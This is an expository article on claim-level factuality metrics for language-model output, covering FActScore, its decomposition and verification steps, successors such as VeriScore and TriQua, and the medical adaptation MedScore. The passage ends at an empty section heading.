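# FActScore, MedScore and the checking of generated text claim by claim against a reference corpus

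## What a claim-level factuality score measures

Claim-level factuality evaluation measures how much of a machine-written text agrees with a trusted source. The evaluator splits the text into short statements, checks each one against a chosen body of reference text, and reports the share that the reference text supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed the best-known method, FActScore, for biographies written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other researchers have since adapted it for open-ended web questions, medical answers (MedScore) and clinical notes.

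A *claim* is a short statement containing one piece of information; Min and colleagues call it an "atomic fact". The *reference corpus* is the text the evaluator checks claims against, such as Wikipedia, a library of medical papers or one patient's record.

### Why one verdict per text fails

A single true-or-false verdict suits a short quiz answer but not a long text, which can mix true and false claims. The ChatGPT biographies in the 2023 FActScore study averaged about 155 words and 35 claims. If one of them had a single wrong date, calling it true would be incorrect, and calling it false would fail to distinguish it from a biography that is entirely made up.

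Judging sentence by sentence has the same problem, because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 claims on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Some earlier evaluators added a "partly supported" label, but people disagree about where partial support begins. Others passed a sentence only if every piece of it had support. Min and colleagues give an example of two texts that both score zero under this rule, although one has two thirds of its claims supported and the other a tenth.

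### The pipeline on an invented biography

Suppose a model writes this about a botanist who does not exist: "Edda Lindqvist was a Norwegian botanist born in 1902. She discovered two species of moss and taught at the University of Bergen until her death."

The first step, usually called *decomposition*, splits the text into claims, six in this case. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "she" becomes "Edda Lindqvist". The next step is *retrieval*, which searches the reference corpus for passages that bear on each claim. Suppose it finds an encyclopedia entry, also invented: Lindqvist (1904–1981) was a Norwegian botanist who specialised in mosses and lectured at Bergen from 1948 until she retired in 1969. A *verifier*, which may be a person or a language model, then compares each claim with the entry.

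| Claim about Edda Lindqvist | Evidence in the entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She was Norwegian | "Norwegian botanist" | Supported |
| She was a botanist | "Norwegian botanist" | Supported |
| She was born in 1902 | Born in 1904 | Not supported |
| She discovered two species of moss | Specialised in mosses; nothing on discoveries | Not supported |
| She taught at the University of Bergen | Lectured there 1948–1969 | Supported |
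| She taught there until her death | Retired in 1969, died in 1981 | Not supported |

The last step is averaging: three of six, or 0.50.

The moss claim may well be true, since the entry neither confirms nor denies it. A different splitter might also have kept "taught at the University of Bergen until her death" as one claim, and the same biography would then score two out of five, or 0.40.

### The formula

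Write $y$ for a response, $A_y$ for the list of claims in it and $C$ for the reference corpus. The score of the response is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the corpus supports claim $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. That is just supported claims divided by all claims. For a model $M$ and a set of prompts $X$,

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

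where $M_x$ is the model's response to prompt $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. So every response counts equally, however long it is, and prompts that the model declines to answer drop out altogether.

FActScore averages over responses and leaves out refusals, and both choices can change the score considerably even when the outputs and verdicts stay the same. Suppose a model gets three prompts. It answers the first with ten claims, nine of them supported, answers the second with two claims, one of them supported, and refuses the third. FActScore averages 0.9 and 0.5 to get 0.70. Pooling the claims would give 10 out of 12, or 0.83, because the longer response would have more weight. Averaging over responses but counting the refusal as zero would give 1.4 divided by 3, or 0.47.

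Papers differ on whether they pool claims across responses. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), an open-source reimplementation of FActScore, describes a model's score as its supported claims divided by all its claims, which, read literally, is the pooled version. Papers can also differ in how they score responses that contain no claims to check. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with five methods meant to improve factuality and gave these responses a precision of zero. Leaving them out would have raised one method's score from 0.101 to 0.781 on one set of prompts. Anyone comparing scores across two papers should first check how each handles such responses.

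### Three assumptions

Min and colleagues state that the definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the corpus supports a claim, that every claim counts equally, and that the pieces of information in the corpus neither conflict nor overlap. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because that pairing meets these conditions "to a reasonable degree".

Annotators sometimes disagree about whether a claim is supported, even in biographies. When two annotators labelled the same claim differently, about 70% of the cases were open to debate rather than mistakes. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, for the metal detector, but he commercialised the device and did not invent it. These disagreements were a minor problem for biographies, where annotators agreed on about 91% of claims overall, but they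 matter more when the text interprets what people meant. In *FECT* (2025), a study of machine-written claims about call-centre conversations, annotators could not agree on claims about a customer's feelings when no concrete message settled the matter. *FactCorrector* (2026) still defines a supported claim as one that some passage "undebatably" supports.

Giving every claim equal weight is harder to defend. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about how many planets the solar system has. A long answer that says nine instead of eight still scores high, because the wrong total is one claim among many. They also took responses to 6,733 queries and had a language model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in each, which in a medical answer could be the dose. FActScore fell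 by only about 5 to 7% when that information was false and hardly changed when it was missing.

FActScore assumes that its reference corpus doesn't contradict itself, but even Wikipedia sometimes does. Its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave both 2008 and 2009 as the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See. Conflicts are a bigger problem in wider collections. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of open-domain questions turn up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous. It gives the example of a response with six claims, all of which have a supporting document and four of which also have a contradicting one, and says FActScore would give the response a perfect 1.0. That is true if one supporting document is enough, but a verifier that sees both documents at once might accept or reject the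 four disputed claims. *FactReasoner* (2025) attributes the same assumption to several of FActScore's successors.

### Support by a source is not truth

Min and colleagues argue that a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source its readers trust, so they check whether that source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is "globally" true. A false claim therefore counts as supported if the source contains the same error, and a true claim missing from the source counts against the model.

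Omissions matter less when the source covers the topic well. Min and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. This is reassuring for biographies, but the sample is small, and they chose biographies partly because Wikipedia covers them well.

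The score also depends on how much the reference source covers, as an example from *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a project that has language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, shows. For an article on a computational linguistics conference, the evaluators checked ten claims against Wikipedia, which supported four, refuted none and left six undecided. The project reports this as 100% precision because it divides by only the claims that the source supports or refutes. FActScore's formula divides by all ten and would give 40%. When the evaluators switched to a curated set of web pages, five of the undecided claims gained support, which would raise the FActScore figure for the same article to 90%.

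The label "not supported" therefore covers two different situations, one where the source contradicts the claim and one where the source does not address it. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI, Min and colleagues found 13 that a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted and 7 that they rejected because a whole page did not mention something it should have mentioned if true. Most of the rest were subjective statements or annotation mistakes. Some newer work separates the two situations. *It's All Training* (2026) labels contradicted and inconclusive claims separately, although its score still divides supported claims by all claims. The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) also separate refuted claims from those with too little evidence, and they rate each claim's importance. Amatya and colleagues point out that without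 such a split, a true claim for which the search found no support gets the same label as a false one. They call the resulting scores proxies for factuality, which seems accurate.

### Precision and recall

FActScore measures *factual precision*, the share of a text's claims that the corpus supports. It does not measure *factual recall*, the share of the facts a text should contain that appear in it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes recall as how far an answer covers the facts salient to the question, and precision as how far evidence supports the answer's claims.

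A text can have high factual precision and still leave out important information. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that correctly covers her parents, her exclusion from the succession and her half-brother's accession. Its precision is high, but it omits the main turning point in her story, which is how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

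A model can gain precision by writing less. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case with FAITH, a training method whose rewards favour brief answers. The trained model's biographies were one sentence long and averaged 0.4 supported claims each. It had the highest precision of any model in the comparison, 0.374 against 0.351 for the model without FAITH training, but the lowest score on a measure that combines precision with recall.

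Ordinary chatbots also differ widely in how much they write. In 2023 GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision on biographies, but GPT-4 produced about 61 claims per response and ChatGPT 37. Because precision doesn't reflect this difference, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. Recall is harder to measure, because somebody first has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Several later metrics are designed to measure it, though *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) finds that most work on long-form factuality has measured precision.

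### The human study of 2023

The original FActScore results are out of date, but the study is still the reference point for the method. Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The sample ranged from very rare to very frequent names and covered four world regions. They gave InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. Of the three systems, only PerplexityAI combined its language model with a search engine.

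Software split each biography into claims, and annotators corrected the split. Freelance fact-checkers then compared the claims with English Wikipedia and labeled each one Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. "Irrelevant" covered claims about the wrong person and claims that depended on an earlier mistake. For instance, if a model wrongly placed an actress in a television series, the further claim that the series is a television show was labeled Irrelevant.

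| System | FActScore | Supported (%) | Not-supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Refused to answer (%) | Claims per response | Annotator agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 26.3 | 96 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 34.7 | 90 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 40.8 | 88 |

In the table, ChatGPT's score of 58.3 is 50.0 divided by 0.858, the share of prompts it answered. The denominator excludes refusals but includes irrelevant claims. If refusals counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0 and its lead over InstructGPT would shrink by half. If irrelevant claims were excluded, PerplexityAI would score roughly 85.

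The agreement figures are raw percentages, not corrected for chance, from the tenth of the data that two people labelled independently. Labelling cost about $4 per biography, since each one contained dozens of claims and a checker might have to read several Wikipedia pages. The researchers used an automatic verifier for the 6,500 biographies in the second half of the study, which would have cost $26,000 to label by hand at that rate.

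Accuracy was much lower for less famous subjects. ChatGPT went from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's score fell by half over the same range even though it had a search engine. All three systems also did worse in the later parts of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that opening facts such as nationality and profession appear more often in training text, and that early errors lead to later ones. They did not test either explanation, but the pattern is still a reason not to judge a model's long answers by its record on short ones.

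Models have improved considerably since 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that reused the FActScore biography prompts, with the company's o3 model checking claims on the open web. OpenAI's chart of the results, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on those prompts were wrong, compared with 5.7% for o3. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2023 scores, because the test used the web instead of Wikipedia, and the grader listed only claims relevant to the prompt and could mark a claim "unsure".

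OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* also reports errors per response, on prompts representative of everyday ChatGPT use. On these prompts, 12.7% of o3's claims contained a minor or major error. The rate that matters to someone acting on a single answer is the share of responses with at least one major error, which was 22.0%.

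## Splitting text into claims

The decomposition step determines how many claims a text contains and what each one covers, so it affects the score before anyone checks a fact, as the two ways of splitting the invented botanist's biography showed. Researchers have proposed several ways to make this step more reliable, but they disagree, mainly about how large a claim should be and how much of the surrounding text it should include.

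### FActScore's prompt

Min and colleagues split each biography into sentences and gave them to InstructGPT one at a time, with an instruction to break the sentence down into "independent facts". The prompt also contained eight example sentences, each followed by its list of claims.

One example is a sentence about Michael Collins that gives his date of birth, describes him as a retired American astronaut and test pilot, and says he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The worked answer splits it into eight claims. Five cover his birth date, his retirement, his nationality and his two professions. The other three are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.

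Those last three claims are nested, because each repeats the one before it and adds a detail. Getting the year wrong would make one of the eight claims false. Inventing the whole role would make three false, but inventing his nationality would make only one false. How much an error lowers the score depends partly on how many details the sentence attaches to it.

In a second Collins example in the same prompt, the sentence describes him as the back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but one of the listed claims is that he served as the pilot. A back-up pilot flies only if the assigned pilot can't, so this split turns a correct sentence into an incorrect claim.

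In the 2023 human study, editors split InstructGPT's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so InstructGPT split too finely about twice as often as too coarsely. Fact-checkers then read each claim in the context of its sentence and, when claims overlapped, judged only what each one added. Their guidelines give the example of someone who won an Academy Award in 2013 but whose generated biography wrongly says it was a Grammy. The checkers should reject "He won the Grammy Award" but accept "He won the Grammy Award in 2013", because the year is right. An automatic verifier that sees each claim separately would reject both.

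The automatic version of FActScore skips the editing because Min and colleagues found the unedited claims close to human ones. It also leaves pronouns as they are. This does little harm in biographies, because the search for evidence covered only the subject's own Wikipedia page and there was rarely any doubt about who "he" was. When Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from one automatic verifier, they attributed only 7% to missing context. Pronouns could cause more errors if the search covered the whole web, because the results could be about other people.

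### How large a claim should be

Small claims are easier to judge consistently than whole sentences. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade samples of sentences and claims against Wikipedia. The graders agreed on 89 to 92% of the claims, depending on which model had written the text, but on only 82 to 85% of the sentences.

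Sentences by newer models also still mix true and false information. In biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the grader found support for 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences. (Part of that gap arises because the researchers dropped subjective claims and kept every sentence.)

Coarse claims can also cause the opposite error, letting false details through. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tested an earlier decomposer that had used the verifier's confidence to learn when to split text. It produced fewer than two claims per text. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the resulting verdicts were right for 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues attribute the missed errors to the search for evidence, which is unlikely to find what contradicts the one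 false part of a long, mostly true claim.

Very small claims can lose the conditions and names that give them their meaning. Suppose a text states that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at the Sorbonne. The claim that she was at the Sorbonne could be true even if the text has the timing wrong. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, conclude that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit for this reason. Some statements barely split at all. For example, if the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct is split, no fragment conveys its main point, the precedent.

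In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured how much this loss of context can lower accuracy. They tested the same language models on whole claims and on claims rigidly split into who, what, when, where, why and how. Splitting lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop was 27.6 percentage points, from 88.7% to 61.1%, on short claims about Wikipedia content. Checking the evidence again against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy across those 10 combinations.

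This is a harsh test of decomposition because most of the claims were already short and every claim was split into the same six slots. A splitter that adapts to the sentence should lose less. But the partial recovery suggests that much of the loss came from not showing the full claim to the model that judged its parts.

### How the choice of decomposer moves the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, ran several decomposers over the biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study, 500 from each model. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the decomposer, although FActScore's users normally attribute the score to the model that wrote the text.

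The way a sentence is split into claims can change its score. One example is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Suppose the reference corpus describes Babbage as an English mathematician and philosopher. A decomposer that produces two claims, "French mathematician" and "philosopher and food critic", gives the sentence a score of 0, because each claim contains an error. A decomposer that produces four claims, "French", "mathematician", "philosopher" and "food critic", gives it 0.5. One that extracts only "mathematician" gives it a perfect 1.

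To compare decomposers, Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore, which checks each claim against the sentence it came from and ignores the outside world. For a decomposer $D$ and a set of passages $P$,

$$\text{DecompScore}(D) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\sum_{c \in D(p)} \mathbb{I}[s_c \text{ supports } c]$$

where $D(p)$ is the list of claims from passage $p$ and $s_c$ is the sentence that claim $c$ came from. The result is the average number of faithful claims per passage. A decomposer loses credit if it misses information or makes something up.

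The scores ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, so one decomposer found more than twice as many faithful claims as another in the same biographies. FActScore's own prompt scored about 32. Wanner and colleagues wrote the prompt that scored highest, basing it on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the theory that complex statements are built from simple ones. They rewrote FActScore's worked examples by hand so that each claim states a property of one thing or a relation between two things.

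A higher DecompScore doesn't always mean a better split. The three nested claims about Collins and Apollo 11 would all count, because each follows from the original sentence. Finer splitting raises the score, and repetition or lost context doesn't lower it. The score is more useful for finding decomposers that miss or invent information than for deciding how small claims should be.

### Extracting only what can be checked

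FActScore's prompt turns everything in a text into claims, including opinions, examples and advice. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as describing "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". Under this definition, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one claim, whereas FActScore's prompt would probably split it into several.

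VeriScore also splits text one sentence at a time, but it gives the model up to three sentences before the current one and up to one after it, plus the question if the text is an answer. The model can therefore replace "she" with a name while it extracts the claim. SAFE, another 2024 method, does this in a separate rewriting step and then checks whether each claim is relevant. Song and colleagues estimated that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4.

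Three raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts of eight kinds, choosing for each text the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of the 360 judgements. SAFE's lists included claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". The result somewhat overstates VeriScore's advantage, because the raters judged the lists on the quality VeriScore was designed for, and Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. That check is meant to remove claims not worth checking, but they found that it also removes some verifiable ones, so including it might not have changed the result much.

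The number of verifiable claims per sentence varied sensibly with the type of text: 2.08 in GPT-4's biographies, 1.71 in its answers to requests for simple explanations, and 0.03 in its short stories. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the metric, builds on the same definition.

Keeping the modifiers makes a claim harder to confirm, because a search must find support for every part of it. Annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with Google results and marked 55% as supported and only 3% as contradicted. For another 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted at least one part of the claim. Some of those claims were still too vague, such as one about a systematic review of nicotine research that didn't identify the review. VeriScore also excludes advice by design, which is a serious limitation when checking medical answers.

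### Putting the context back

Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular facts", which must meet two criteria. *Decontextuality* is how well a claim stands alone, and *minimality* is how little extra information it needs to do so. These criteria can conflict. In "She taught at the University of Bergen", from the invented botanist's biography, replacing "she" with "Edda Lindqvist" is enough if there is only one Edda Lindqvist. If there are two, the claim might need to be "Edda Lindqvist, the botanist born in 1902, taught at the University of Bergen". But the reference entry gives her birth year as 1904, so adding the year introduces an error into a correct claim about her job.

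Ambiguous names led even the human fact-checkers in the FActScore study to disagree in a few cases, because they had different people in mind, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. Gunjal and Durrett's method for generating molecular facts aims to add only as much information as the claim needs. They report that it balances minimality against verification accuracy when the reference is ambiguous.

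*DnDScore* (2024) proposes giving the verifier both the short claim and its decontextualized version. The verifier judges the short claim as written and uses the longer version only to understand it. In the Lindqvist example, it would use "the botanist born in 1902" to work out who she is, then judge only whether she taught at Bergen. The wrong year would count only against the claim about her birth.

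The order of splitting and decontextualization makes a small difference. *DnDScore* uses DecompScore as the percentage of claims that are faithful, meaning that they follow from the original text. For text by GPT-4, splitting alone produced an average of 77.7 claims, 96.2% of them faithful. Adding context after splitting left the number of claims unchanged, with 96.3% faithful. Adding it before splitting produced 79.9 claims, presumably because some added details became claims themselves, and 96.8% were faithful. Faithfulness was lower for text by some weaker models, falling to about 88% for StableLM when context was added after splitting. These figures suggest that decontextualization seldom distorts the source, but they don't measure whether the final verdicts improve.

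### Separating a statement from its conditions

A claim that keeps its conditions can fail because of one wrong detail. To address this, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the core statement and its conditions as separate parts of one claim. The core is a triple of subject, relation and object. Conditions such as a date or a place become *qualifiers* attached to it.

In one example, a text states that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims, one for each statement. TriQua also extracts two, but it attaches the year and the exclusion to the population claim as qualifiers. The search and the verifier both receive the whole population claim, including its qualifiers. If the claim fails, the verifier marks which part is wrong.

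The score counts each triple and each qualifier as one unit, after removing duplicates. The France example has four units, so if only the year is wrong, the text scores 0.75 (3 out of 4) with TriQua and 0.50 (1 out of 2) with VeriScore.

Partial credit makes sense when the remaining parts are informative on their own. It is harder to defend when the condition decides whether the statement is true. If France had 64.5 million people in some other year but not in 2026, the statement about 2026 is false, yet TriQua would still count two of the statement's three units as correct.

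Liu and colleagues tested the method on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels from the FActScore study. They ran each method with five language models.

| Method | Form of a claim | Correlation with human scores | Average error per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Triple without qualifiers | 0.86–0.90 | 0.085–0.101 |
| VeriScore | Sentence with modifiers | 0.88–0.89 | 0.087–0.090 |
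| TriQua | Triple with qualifiers | 0.89–0.91 | 0.079–0.085 |

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models, but it beat VeriScore by less than one percentage point each time. The human scores also came from FActScore's small claims, which favors methods that count small units. The evidence better supports the conclusion that three quite different ways of splitting text all came within about 8 to 10 percentage points of the human score on average.

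### Training a decomposer

Magomere and colleagues start from the idea that the best claim size depends on the verifier, and train a decomposer on the verifier's results. Their model works through four steps for each sentence:

1. It finds the part that somebody could check, if there is one.
2. It rewrites that part so that it stands alone.
3. It identifies relationships that the split must preserve, such as cause, time or attribution.
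4. It splits the result into claims.

They first trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 13,700 examples from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several splits of a sentence and training favours those with above-average rewards. One reward covers formatting. Another comes from a language model that checks the claims for explicit names, necessary conditions and invented additions. The third comes from the verifier and equals

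$$1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't, and $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's support probabilities for the claims. A split earns more when it leads the verifier confidently to the right answer.

The table shows averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight.

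| Decomposer | Claims per text | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt, 8B model | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore's prompt, 8B model | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Four-step prompt, 8B model, no training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| Four-step prompt, 405B model | 8.7 | 71.1 |
| Four-step method, trained 8B model | 8.1 | 71.8 |

FActScore's prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the trained model, and its verdicts were less accurate. But the benefit of training came entirely from the four biography settings, and the reinforcement learning had also used biographies. On general-knowledge answers by ChatGPT, the trained model scored 67.2% and the same model without training scored 68.6%. On the Copilot answers, they scored 59.2% and 60.0%.

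A version trained with only the formatting and verifier rewards adapted to one verifier and one kind of text. It split text less, and its score on the general-knowledge answers fell to 64.9%.

One of the biography sentences shows how a decomposer's mistake can be counted as the writer's. The sentence correctly gives Harrison Ford's date and place of birth and names his parents. VeriScore and the trained model each split it into four claims.

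| VeriScore's claim | Trained model's claim |
|---|---|
| Ford's birth date was July 13, 1942 | Same |
| His birthplace was Chicago, Illinois | Same |
| His **father** was a former radio actress named Dorothy | His **mother** was a former radio actress named Dorothy |
| His father was an advertising executive named John William "Christopher" Ford | Same |

If the verifier accepts everything except the mangled claim, the sentence scores 0.75 with VeriScore's split and 1.00 with the trained model's. Magomere and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a sentence passes only if all its claims do, so the verdict was "not supported" with VeriScore's split and "supported" with the trained model's. FActScore's prompt did worse on the same sentence, producing a string of variations on the birth date, including "1942 is a year" and "July is a month", and the verdict was again "not supported".

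### An audit of 410 claims

Outright mistakes like the one about Ford's father seem to be rare with a stronger model and straightforward text. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split responses into claims, and two of them checked 410 of the claims by hand. They found 409 faithful to the original responses. Thirteen claims, or 3.2%, needed surrounding text to make sense, and the model had missed three claims.

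The 410 claims came from only 15 responses, three each about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For the four non-biographical categories, the researchers chose the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles and asked the models to write some facts about them. The responses therefore tend to be plain statements about one named subject. Pronouns usually have a clear referent, and few statements depend on who the reader is or what happened earlier.

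The audit also didn't test whether the claims were the right size or worth checking. "1942 is a year" would probably count as faithful, and so would all three nested claims about Michael Collins. The result is good evidence that a recent model can split encyclopedic text without changing its meaning, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with a medical answer, where a recommendation may apply only to adults, or only if the symptoms last more than a few days.

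## Splitting medical answers into claims: MedScore

Much of a medical answer is advice, often conditional, or sympathy rather than statements of fact. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) reworks the claim-level method for answers to patients' questions. The largest change is a new prompt for splitting answers into claims.

### Why decomposers built on biographies fail

A sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" names its subject, and its truth doesn't depend on who reads it. Answers to patients, by contrast, contain advice ("I recommend you take ibuprofen"), commands ("Start with small steps"), conditions ("If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor") and reassurance ("Your pain can be very tiring").

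In a health forum answer about the quickest way to lose weight, the writer suggests starving yourself, mentions having heard of laxatives, recommends against it, and adds that quick weight loss is never healthy. FActScore's prompt splits this answer into nine claims, and Huang and colleagues consider only the last one valid, that quick weight loss is never healthy. The others include "There is a recommendation being discussed" and "The speaker has heard of using laxatives". VeriScore extracts no claims, so the suggestion of starvation would go unchecked.

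Adding context to each claim afterwards, as DnDScore does, doesn't solve the problem either. When Huang and colleagues ran DnDScore on medical answers, "I spoke to your doctor" became "I spoke to the doctor responsible for your care". The longer version identifies the doctor more clearly, but no medical reference could confirm that the conversation took place.

### The error types

Huang and colleagues distinguish seven ways a split can go wrong. Omission is a fault in the list of claims as a whole, and the other six occur in individual claims.

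| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim reports a personal event or offers comfort | "I spoke with your doctor" |
| Hallucinated | The claim distorts the sentence or adds to it | Advice that raising the wrist helps with swelling becomes "there is swelling in your wrist" |
| Incomplete | The claim loses a condition or modifier | A statement that people told they have low fertility may still conceive becomes a statement about "individuals" |
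| Wrongly structured | The claim is a command, or sits inside a phrase such as "they said" | "Keep the splint on" |
| Context-dependent | The claim needs the surrounding text to make sense | "If you stop doing these exercises, they won't be effective" |
| Redundant | The claim repeats another with a small change | A reminder "not to worry too much", listed again with "about the day-to-day changes" added |
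| Omitted | Important information produces no claim | VeriScore's empty list for the weight-loss answer |

Incomplete claims are probably the most dangerous of these in medicine. If a treatment is right for adults but wrong for infants, plenty of medical literature can still support a claim that omits the word "adults".

The "unverifiable" category can also exclude medical judgements that might be mistaken. It covers statements about the particular patient, such as "you are experiencing pain", because no general reference can verify them. But one answer in the dataset tells a patient that the antibody injections they received at their last visit were unnecessary. MedScore's instructions exclude this judgement because it concerns a past event.

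### How AskDocsAI was built

Huang and colleagues developed MedScore on AskDocsAI, a set of 300 question-answer pairs drawn from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public. They collected posts from the end of 2015 to the end of 2022 and kept replies from users labelled as physicians on the forum. They removed posts that had links or fewer than 50 words. If several physicians had replied, they took the earliest reply or the most prominently marked one. This left 343 pairs, from which they chose 300. They call the choice random but also say that it favoured clarity, comprehensiveness and a range of topics.

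A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, then rewrote each doctor's reply to be friendlier and easier to understand. It was instructed not to add diagnoses or treatments. The rewritten answers average 6.7 sentences, compared with 5.1 in the doctors' replies.

In one case, a massage therapist asked how long recovery would take after surgery to remove cysts from both wrists. The doctor replied that "most surgeons I know" recommend waiting four to eight weeks before returning to physically demanding work. In the rewritten answer, this became a recommendation by most surgeons, "based on their knowledge". MedScore's claim omits that phrase and covers surgeons in general, not just those the doctor knows. The verifier rejects the claim because the passages it receives contain no such general recommendation.

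The rewriting prompt also told the model to act as an assistant passing on a doctor's message, and suggested wording such as "I spoke to your doctor and they recommended". As a result, many sentences in AskDocsAI begin with phrases like "They mentioned that" or "Your doctor wanted to reassure you", which a chatbot answering a patient directly would have no reason to use. These phrases often lead to unverifiable and wrongly structured claims, so FActScore's prompt probably does worse on AskDocsAI than it would on ordinary chatbot answers.

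### The prompt

MedScore gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one sentence at a time along with the complete answer. The instructions ask it to:

- leave out personal experiences and accounts of past events
- keep the sentence's conditions in the claims
- turn advice and opinions into plain statements
- turn commands into statements that doing something "is helpful for some conditions"
- replace phrases such as "your partner" with a general description, such as people with a certain illness
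- write "No verifiable claim" if the sentence contains nothing to check.

Ten worked examples follow. Huang and colleagues describe them as five positive and five negative, but "negative" doesn't mean a bad split. It means a sentence with nothing to check, such as an invitation to get in touch with further questions. (The printed prompt actually has six sentences that yield claims and four that don't.)

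One example splits a sentence saying that "these substances" may benefit muscle and bone but also carry risks and side effects. The result is four claims, one each for muscle, bone, risks and side effects. Every claim names anabolic steroids, a term taken from earlier in the medical answer.

Some of the other examples break the rules they are supposed to illustrate. In one, a patient is recovering from surgery, and the doctor recommends increasing activity gradually once the soreness starts to subside. The worked answer includes the claim "People with soreness should start with small steps", which omits both the surgery and the condition that the soreness is subsiding, so it is incomplete by the definition in the table. Another example produces the claim that Spanish is one of the languages spoken by patients in "doctors' area". The claim doesn't say which area, and no medical corpus would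 contain the evidence to check it.

The rule for commands is more worrying because it changes what the verifier checks. "Take ibuprofen for pain" becomes "ibuprofen is helpful for pain", which is true in general, but the instruction could still harm a patient with a stomach ulcer. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests language models that explain hospital discharge to patients, keeps such instructions specific by splitting them into statements that could be true or false "about this patient's care". It makes two claims, one for the dose and one for the warning, from an instruction to take 100 mg of metoprolol once a day and not to stop suddenly. Checking those claims requires a record of what the patient should be taking, which a question on Reddit doesn't provide.

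*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a medical statement's truth in general differs from its truth for a specific patient. Its annotators labelled 2,524 passages from medical answers twice, once as general medical statements and once for the patient or question at hand. The two labels differed for 124 passages (4.9%), mostly in answers about exam-style patient cases. MedScore would tend to miss these errors because its claims are general.

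### Which parts of the prompt matter

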